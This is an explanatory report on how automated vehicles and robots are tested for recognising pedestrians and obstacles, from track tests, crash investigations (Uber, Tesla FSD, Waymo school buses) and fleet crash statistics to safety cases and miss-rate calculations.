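AAA tested four cars by day and by night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes and then in the fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that American road workers wear. It ran the same night-time test on earlier versions of the four models in 2019. The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Night, 2019 model | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
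|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All | 0 of 16 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The improvement since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance. The effect of the clothing is harder to judge. Overall, the cars did slightly better at night when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, but the Accord stopped responding to the dummy at all. The Accord's result could still be due to chance. If clothing made no difference and the Accord avoided the dummy in two of ten night runs, there would be a 22 per cent chance that both successes fell among the five runs with ordinary clothes. AAA ran all its tests on dry asphalt, so the results do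 not cover rain.

A larger experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. A pedestrian dummy crossed from either side of the road, under three levels of street lighting, in one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Two more conditions used high beams, making 26. The researchers ran 167 trials, with up to three for each SUV in each condition, stopping after two if both gave the same clear result.

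The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in 2 per cent of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84 per cent and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. The Honda did not slow down in any trial across the 12 conditions with the reflective jacket or the strips. The Mazda slowed for the jacket but never for the strips. Under the brightest street lighting, it slowed by 84 per cent on average when the dummy wore plain black, but not at all when the dummy wore strips.

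The strips help human drivers because they show the movement of a walking body. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have detected disconnected pieces rather than a person, but their test could not confirm the cause. They also left open whether strips on fluorescent workwear would have the same effect as strips on black cloth. AAA's night-time results suggest that this depends on the car, since the Camry avoided the dummy in full workwear in all five runs and the Accord in none.

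IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes earlier night tests of eight small SUVs. A researcher reports that some systems did much better than others in the dark but that no single type of technology stood out, so buyers have no simple rule for choosing by sensor type.

### Vans, pickups and a disappearing child

The newest results are from October 2026, when IIHS (2026) published its first crash-avoidance ratings for 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups, using the same procedure as for passenger cars. In the pedestrian test, two vehicles earned the top rating of "good", three were "acceptable", four "marginal" and two "poor". The two rated "poor" had no automatic emergency braking.

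Several vehicles had more trouble detecting a child dummy in daylight than an adult dummy at night. In some runs the vehicle detected the child at a distance and then lost it as it approached. IIHS suggests that the child's height and the vehicle's tall front end may together be the cause, because the sensors are near the rear-view mirror. If so, a child close to the bumper is in the sensors' blind spot. A dataset test could not reveal this, because its images come from cameras mounted on other vehicles.

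### One attempt per scenario

The largest public comparison of driver assistance took place in China in July 2025, when the car website Dongchedi staged dangerous situations on a closed motorway and in city streets with assisted driving switched on. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that the test covered 36 models and 15 scenarios, with an average pass rate of 35.74 per cent. Only 47 per cent of the cars coped with a truck at roadworks on a motorway at night, and 58 per cent stopped for a child running into the road. Fifteen models failed all the motorway scenarios.

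Some reports of the test are misleading. The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) gives 216 as the number of crashes, but 216 is the number of motorway runs (36 cars in six scenarios), and Teslas passed five of the six scenarios. Not every model attempted all 15 scenarios. Only 26 cars drove the nine city scenarios, according to Davidson's *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations* (2025).

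Each car attempted each scenario once. Tesla's Model X passed eight of the nine city scenarios and its Model 3 passed five, but one attempt each is too few to show whether the cars really differ. Critics also complained that conditions were poorly controlled and alleged that people had interfered with some runs. Dongchedi replied that the results apply only to the scenarios tested and were not meant as a ranking. The low average is still informative because it comes from hundreds of runs, but the scenarios were chosen for their difficulty, so it does not mean that assisted driving fails on two drives out of three.

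### Robots that have to stop for people

Tests of mobile robots follow the same pattern at lower speeds. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, tested a waist-high robot that collects litter in parks. Industrial safety standards are mostly written for healthy adults who know the machine, so the safety experts made their own test pieces for public spaces. A cone topped by a cylinder, one metre tall in total, represented a five-year-old child, and a cylinder 50 centimetres high represented the same child squatting. The other test pieces were a hiking pole and a chrome pipe 1.1 centimetres thick, which represented the leg of a charcoal grill that the robot might knock over.

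The robot's camera usually detected the test pieces but missed the grill leg. The camera was not part of the robot's certified safety equipment, which relied on a bumper that stops the robot on contact. The experts therefore also drove the robot into force-measuring devices at its normal speed of 0.3 metres per second. Under remote control, the robot went faster and its impact exceeded the acceptable force. A second robot, which sweeps a pedestrian underpass and uses a certified laser scanner, stopped for a black test cylinder and at the edge of a staircase.

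Testers need to know what litter is actually present to interpret the robot's count. During a 41-minute run in a Munich park, the robot's log recorded 219 collected items, including litter already in the park and some rotten leaves that the software had counted as cigarette butts. The testers had put out 23 items, of which the robot collected 16. Most of the seven misses occurred because the robot steered around people and never reached the litter, while some bottle caps were stuck in the grass. The 70 per cent success rate is therefore a poor measure of recognition alone.

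*Safety* (2025), a test procedure for farm robots from the British agricultural robotics network ARRNet, uses standing and moving dummies, a trolley and cardboard boxes. The robot drives at 0.5 to 1 metre per second and must either stop at least 30 centimetres away from them or pass them with the same clearance. It must first pass ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure* (2025), in which it stands still and only has to signal that it has detected a person or obstacle. Testing detection separately makes a later collision easier to explain.

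To pass, a robot must detect obstacles in at least 95 per cent of trials, but the procedure requires only five repeats of each test. The robot therefore has to succeed all five times, and one that misses a fifth of obstacles would still pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

*REDA* (Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated outdoor test stand in Osnabrück that collects many more runs. It moves a child dummy through a sensor's detection area every three hours, day and night, and also whenever rain or fog sets in. The schedule alone gives nearly 3,000 runs a year. Every six milliseconds, the stand records where the dummy is and whether the sensor reports it, which gives a map of missed and false detections. Eight manufacturers supplied 15 sensor systems, including cameras, radar and lidar. The trade-off is that the stand tests only sensors and their software,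 so it cannot show whether a complete machine would stop in time.

### What a few runs can establish

A car that fails a share f of runs will pass n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
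|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The Camry's five successes out of five at night are therefore compatible with hitting a pedestrian in almost half of such encounters. Its 20 successes across all four conditions lower this upper limit to 14 per cent, if the conditions are equally difficult. Small differences between cars are also weak evidence that one is more reliable. The Model 3 avoided the dummy in four night runs and the Malibu in one, but if two equally reliable cars had five successes between them, the Model 3 would lead by at least this much about one time in ten. Track tests are far too short to establish the failure rates that matter for driverless cars, which take millions of hours to measure.

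As with test driving, it takes far fewer runs to expose a bad system than to show that a system is reliable. A car that fails half the time has only a 3 per cent chance of passing five runs in a row.

More runs would not remove the difference between dummies and people. A dummy on a platform crosses in a straight line at constant speed, whereas a person may hesitate, run or push a pram. The right substitute also depends on the sensor. A cloth-covered cylinder is a reasonable stand-in for a child if a laser scanner only has to measure the distance to it, but a camera network trained on photographs of people is unlikely to label it a person. Meltebrink and colleagues used a standard child dummy made for car tests, but had to change its surface to meet the optical requirements for industrial vehicles. Neither a pass nor a failure with a dummy therefore proves whether the machine would detect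 a real child.

The pedestrian tests described here also put something in the vehicle's path in every run. A car that braked for every shadow would therefore get full marks, even though it would be dangerous on a motorway. To measure false alarms, testers would have to add runs in which the car should keep driving, such as one where the dummy stops at the kerb.

Only track tests let outsiders compare finished products under equal conditions. Manufacturers choose what to publish about their own tests, and dataset scores describe detectors that may never go into a car. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly all new American vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) now have automatic emergency braking, so buyers have more reason to compare how well it works. Crash records give the track tests some support. Kidd and Spivey cite an earlier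 study in which pedestrian braking systems reduced reported pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but brought no benefit on unlit roads at night, conditions in which cars also do worst in track tests.

Publishing the test procedure makes comparisons fair, but it also lets manufacturers prepare for the exact test. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design systems too narrowly around them, and recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothes. The Honda's behaviour is consistent with this concern, since it slowed for black and white clothing under street lights but never for reflective clothing, although gaps in its training images could have the same effect. Testers could also draw the clothing, speed and crossing point at random from a published range, so that manufacturers would have to prepare for the whole range. However, they would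 then learn less about each combination from the same number of runs.

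## Crash investigations and the records of deployed fleets

Track tests use situations chosen in advance, while crash investigations start from a failure on a real road. Investigators work backwards through the vehicle's logs and can sometimes tell whether the software missed an object, mislabelled it, or recognised it but responded badly. Two federal bodies do most of this work in the US. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines causes and recommends changes but cannot order them. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, looks for defects and can order a recall.

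### The pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official report on the crash. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 70 km/h, a car covers some 109 metres in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to stop on dry asphalt with a one-second reaction time.

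In those seconds the software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", vehicle, "other", bicycle, "other" and bicycle again, according to Planetizen's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn't Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 110 metres away.

The changes of label did more harm than any single wrong label. The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its previous positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it did not predict that such an object would cross the road. According to *Blind Spot*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, it also restarted its tracking with every new label. Each restart discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, which a tracker needs to calculate speed and heading. The car therefore kept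 going as if its lane would stay clear.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to avoid braking for false detections, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, took the wheel too late.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians, because the developers already knew which case it had to handle.

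The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and that Arizona's authorities had collected no safety data from the companies testing there. A count of crashes by official probable cause would list this one under driver distraction and omit the recognition failure.

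### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars equipped with FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites as the reason four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in November 2023, and another caused an injury.

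In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it examines a suspected defect in depth. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 cars and nine incidents, still with one death. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

The investigators found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead, or had never detected it, in additional crashes they learned of through Tesla's answers. The system that should notice when the cameras can't see properly had also failed, either because it did not register the problem or because it warned the driver too late to react. NHTSA defines the suspected defect as the failure to warn the driver in time. That definition fits driver assistance, in which the human has to catch the detector's misses, but it also means that Tesla could remedy the defect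 with better warnings and leave the detector as unreliable in fog as before.

Tesla began to develop an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if it had been installed in the cars. This could mean that drivers would have been warned earlier, but not necessarily that the crashes would have been prevented. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it was concerned that even the updated system failed to warn drivers properly.

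NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, shows how much the regulator still had to find out. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For two versions of the warning system, it asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases, and training images showing fog, glare or dust. It requests all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only design. It also asks how Tesla has reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections.

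Other questions concern what drivers believe about the system. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. The agency also lists 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each matches what the system can do. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene.

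NHTSA's investigation of "reduced visibility" covers only conditions that the car cannot counteract by itself. The letter gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that a car can counteract, with wipers and headlights. In the cross-weather test of five detectors, however, darkness cut accuracy by half or more, while fog hardly reduced it. Tesla could therefore satisfy NHTSA on glare, fog and dust without showing that the system warns drivers when it performs badly at night.

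Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As far as public reports show, the engineering analysis was still open in early December, and there had been no recall.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

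According to Waymo, its cars recognised the school buses but responded to them wrongly. The company's explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the problem to software dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars have a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in its way, and make the car drive on to clear a path. A dataset test would have counted such a bus as correctly detected.

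This explanation comes from the manufacturer, and it leaves out whether the software had correctly recognised the flashing lights and the stop arm when each car moved off. Waymo installed new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for an oncoming school bus. It sent a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes this sequence but does not yet give a probable cause. The software had evidently recognised that the vehicle might be a school bus,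 and a person gave the wrong answer about its signals. Five other vehicles passed the bus during that stop.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. The agency says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete, and that it has not yet determined why. The total number of incidents is confidential in the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March.

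The public record therefore does not show whether the cars in the later incidents failed to recognise the buses, misread their signals, or recognised both and drove on anyway. The right fix depends on which of these happened. The 2025 fix mainly stopped the cars from giving priority to getting out of the bus's way, which would not help a car whose software or remote assistant had classified the signals as off.

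Waymo has acknowledged a recognition failure more directly in another case. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, says the cars did not recognise the signs in Phoenix. For the Bay Area, it gives two possible causes: "failing to recognize the construction zone" and putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards. It does not say how often each applied.

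Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had new software, and resumed it on 25 June. But when Austin's school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, it refused, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating once it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic rules.

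### The robot arm and the box of peppers

In November 2023, an industrial robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a man at a produce distribution centre in South Gyeongsang, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run, which the company had already postponed because of a problem with that sensor. The robot's arm seized him and pressed him against the conveyor belt. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently identified him as a box, and news outlets around the world repeated this.

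Local police gave the Associated Press a different account. Video showed the man approaching the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably set off the arm. A police official said the robot had not confused a human with a box, because it was a simple machine whose sensors only detected boxes. On this account, the sensor correctly detected the box, but the machine could not recognise the person holding it.

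The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the robot had a "person" class but mislabelled the man, a better detector might have saved him. If it had no such class, protection had to come from a fence, a locked gate or a scanner that stops the arm when anything enters its area, none of which needs to recognise a person. The public evidence does not establish that this was a recognition error, although the case is often cited as one.

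### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crash investigations explain individual failures but don't show how common they are. Researchers assess frequency by comparing a fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Waymo has the most extensive record. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, is the most detailed comparison with human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage from Waymo itself. The human drivers drove similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues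 from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, uses liability claims instead. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) gives Waymo's own headline figure.

| Source | Distance | Measure | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million miles | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
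| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million miles | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76–98% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million miles | Injury claims (2, against 26 expected) | 92% | 72–99% |
| Waymo, quoted by Bloomberg | not given | Injury crashes with pedestrians | "twelve times fewer" (92%) | not given |

The limits in the third row are calculated from the two claims alone, treating the 26 expected claims as exact. A headline figure needs such limits because a ratio based on few crashes is very uncertain. If a fleet has three pedestrian crashes where human drivers would have had 36, its rate is twelve times lower, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 58. With 30 crashes against 360, the true ratio would lie between about 8 and 18.

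An average of all human drivers includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo's cars with people driving recent models. The reduction in injury claims was still 90 per cent. The large advantage in injury crashes is unlikely to be due to chance or to old cars in the comparison group, although people from Waymo took part in both studies.

Driving 100 million miles without a death would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as they are would have a one-in-three chance of doing the same. That distance is also far short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation.

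No equally sound comparison exists for Tesla's FSD. A supervising driver corrects some of its errors, so any crash rate describes the driver and the system together. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, perhaps mostly on easy roads. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, including manual driving. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. Dividing by the 3.2 million cars in the investigation would not work, because that number includes cars whose owners rarely use FSD.

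### Why few crashes need not mean good recognition

The rate of crashes due to recognition errors is the product of three quantities:

objects met per mile × share not recognised in time × share of those errors that end in a crash.

A crash rate does not show how often a fleet's vehicles fail to recognise objects. Suppose one fleet fails to recognise one pedestrian in 10,000 in time, and one in 1,000 of these errors ends in a collision. A second fleet fails ten times as often, but its cars drive slowly and leave more room, so only one error in 10,000 ends in a collision. Both fleets hit one pedestrian in ten million. If the second company raises its speeds or expands to a city with faster traffic, its crash rate could rise sharply even if its detector stays the same.

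The third term is often small because other people prevent the crash, as when a pedestrian steps back or another driver brakes. Waymo's 13 construction-zone events involved serious errors, but the recall report describes no collision in any of them, so crash statistics would not include them.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that such errors are harmless. Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and Waymo reported no collisions. If the cases are independent, the chance of a collision each time could still be as high as 15 per cent, by the same calculation as for a car that passes 19 track tests in a row.

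A crash can also happen when recognition works. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before the collision, and the child had minor injuries. The braking suggests that the car had detected the child, although perhaps too late. This crash adds one to a count of injury crashes, just as it would if the car had never detected anybody.

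Much of Waymo's advantage may therefore have little to do with recognition. Replacing human drivers eliminates drink-driving, texting at the wheel and speeding through red lights to save time. Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction in crashes at intersections, where such behaviour causes many crashes. The crash record is good evidence for a passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi in a city where the fleet already operates, but measuring how often the detector misses a pedestrian requires other data.

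### Crashes and near misses that nobody reports

Near misses would supply some of that data, because they are far more frequent than crashes, but the federal reporting rules cover only crashes. If a driver takes over from FSD just before the car would hit a stopped lorry, the detector has failed as completely as it would have in a crash, but the failure is not reported. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 such failures, the crash reports contain 1 per cent of them. If drivers then become less attentive and catch only 98, the number of crashes doubles even though the detector has not changed.

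The school-bus violations became known partly because many buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. Few other recognition errors have an independent record. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it had a single incident on file, but it judged from Waymo's mileage that earlier ones were likely.

Crash reports are also incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The nine incidents are therefore a minimum. Reports can also be late. Tesla did not report the fatal crash of November 2023 until June 2024.

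The public sees even less than the regulator does. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records in which the system was active but much of what happened is redacted. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports another such case, in which a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. "Engaged" means only that the system was switched on, so it does not show whether the software failed to recognise something, steered wrongly for another reason or was overridden by the driver.

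Human crash figures have gaps too, since drivers often settle minor collisions without telling the police. Compared with these figures, a robotaxi company that reports every minor collision would look worse than it should, while a carmaker with poor records would look better than it should. Researchers can reduce the bias from unreported human crashes by comparing only crashes that are likely to be reported, such as those in which an airbag inflates. These are rarer, so the comparison needs data from more miles of driving.

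Companies could measure recognition more directly from their own logs by counting how often a car first detects an object too late to stop comfortably. Waymo evidently monitors something similar, because its engineers found the school-bus problem while analysing a rise in such events. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for comparable figures, including the time between the first sign of poor visibility and the warning to the driver. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, which would prevent outside researchers from checking them against the crash record.

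## Safety cases and engineering standards

Recall figures, track tests and crash records each provide only partial evidence of whether a machine is safe, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

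### Building a small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless delivery van in one town, during the day, in clear weather or rain. The company's main claim is that recognition errors will cause the van to hit a pedestrian less than once in ten million hours. The company can't afford a test that would support this claim directly, so it divides the claim into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
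|---|---|---|
| In clear daylight, the detector finds pedestrians in time for the van to stop | Recall on labelled images from the town, counting only pedestrians within stopping distance | The misses may all involve the same kind of person, such as wheelchair users |
| It also does so in rain | A weather test in real rain | The town may have heavier rain than the test did |
| In other conditions, such as fog, the van notices and pulls over | A monitor test: the share of foggy approaches with a warning in time | The monitor may react only when the fog is already dense |
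| The remaining errors are rare enough to meet the main claim | A calculation from missed images to collisions | Successive misses may not be independent |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these rows. The first three claims together cover every condition the van can encounter, and the fourth converts error rates into collision rates. The main claim needs all four, so a doubt that defeats any one of them, which engineers call a defeater, defeats the whole case. The company can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim, for instance by keeping the van in its depot during heavy rain.

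*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven sources of uncertainty that can serve as a checklist for finding defeaters. These are an unclear definition of the object, gaps in the tested situations, scenes that hide the object, sensor limits, labelling mistakes, doubt about what the network has learned, and differences between testing and operation. Even an unclear definition can change a recall figure. For example, if a pedestrian is defined as a person on the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle, people labelling the images may disagree about whether someone pushing a scooter with one foot counts.

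### A published case and its gaps

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) is a country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. A radar finds objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then rejects images that look unlike the training images, so the car doesn't brake for something like a traffic cone.

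The case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. In its six stages, developers define the learned component's role, set its safety requirements, collect suitable data, train the model, verify it on data not used in training, and test it inside the complete system. This produces 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that engineers have to fill in and check argument templates like those in AMLAS by hand, which may not be practical for a large system with several learned components.

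The table gives SMIRK's main verification results.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor solved the problem of false detections but made misses about 18 times as frequent. It also made them persist, because SMIRK permanently ignores any object the monitor has rejected.

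The complete SMIRK system had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of five-image sequences, which exceeds the 1 per cent allowed by the written requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their results table uses a limit of 3 per cent.

In the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the monitor added involved a simulated road worker, the only adult man in the verification images. The training images contained no road workers, so the monitor apparently treated him as an unfamiliar object. If each of the three people in the verification data appears equally often, the complete system missed him in about 9 per cent of images within 50 metres, above the 7 per cent limit. Borg and colleagues checked this limit separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, but not for the road worker.

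### From a tolerable crash risk to a miss rate

SMIRK's 7 per cent limit comes from earlier research, not from a tolerable number of collisions. Many safety cases similarly lack a link between the vehicle's safety target and the detector's test scores, and Salay and colleagues designed a template to provide one. The template can start from a tolerable crash risk and work back to the errors the detector may make, whereas the Markov-chain calculation described earlier predicts the vehicle's behaviour from the detector's errors.

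Its central idea is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving situation with a sequence of recognition errors that would cause a crash in it. In the left-turn example from earlier, the errors might be enough missed detections of the oncoming vehicle to make the road seem clear. The developer lists these patterns without overlaps and divides the tolerable risk among them:

tolerable crash rate ≥ R + Σ E × M × C.

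Here E is how often the situation occurs, M is the probability that the detector then produces the error sequence, and C is the probability that a crash follows. R covers causes missing from the list. M is an average over conditions such as clear weather and rain, weighted by how often each occurs in that situation.

The delivery van can illustrate the calculation, with invented numbers throughout. The company tolerates 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour and reserves four fifths of this for other patterns and for R. That leaves 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the pattern "pedestrian ahead, missed in ten images in a row", ten images being all the time the van has to start braking. The van has to brake for a pedestrian twice an hour, and half the pedestrians it fails to detect jump clear. M must therefore be no more than

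2 × 10⁻⁸ / (2 × 0.5) = 2 × 10⁻⁸.

The company splits this equally between clear weather, with 90 per cent of the encounters, and rain, with 10 per cent.

| Condition | Allowed probability of ten misses | Allowed miss rate per image, if misses are independent | Allowed miss rate per image, if each miss repeats with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 16% | 1 in 35 million |
| Rain | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 20% | 1 in 3.9 million |

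If misses are independent, many detectors could meet the requirement. If they persist, none could plausibly do so.

The company must also show that the van can hit a pedestrian in this situation only if the ten misses occur, for example by simulating many approaches and examining every crash. For R, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6 per cent. This assumes that driverless vehicles crash in the same ways as human-driven ones.

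Salay and colleagues used real test data to analyse one pattern, in which a lidar detector, PointPillars, misses a stopped car ahead. The vehicle approaches at 40 km/h and receives ten lidar frames per second. They found that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for about half a second, or five frames, makes a crash unavoidable. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine misses, so the pattern includes at least 14 misses among the 55 frames of the approach. Because the test data were limited, they used the upper end of a 99 per cent confidence interval for each miss rate.

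| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.001% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

Crowded scenes are rare and the detector did slightly better in them, but they account for 89 per cent of the calculated risk because the test included only 67 crowded frames. If it had included as many crowded frames as ordinary ones, with the same measured miss rates, the calculated risk would have fallen almost ninefold without any change to the detector.

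The final result is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per tenth of a second, or one crash every 126 hours. The calculation cautiously assumes that a stopped car waits at every intersection and that every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash. But it also assumes that the misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues accept is wrong for unusual cars. If the detector missed 5.2 per cent of cars throughout the approach, the same method would give about four crashes an hour.

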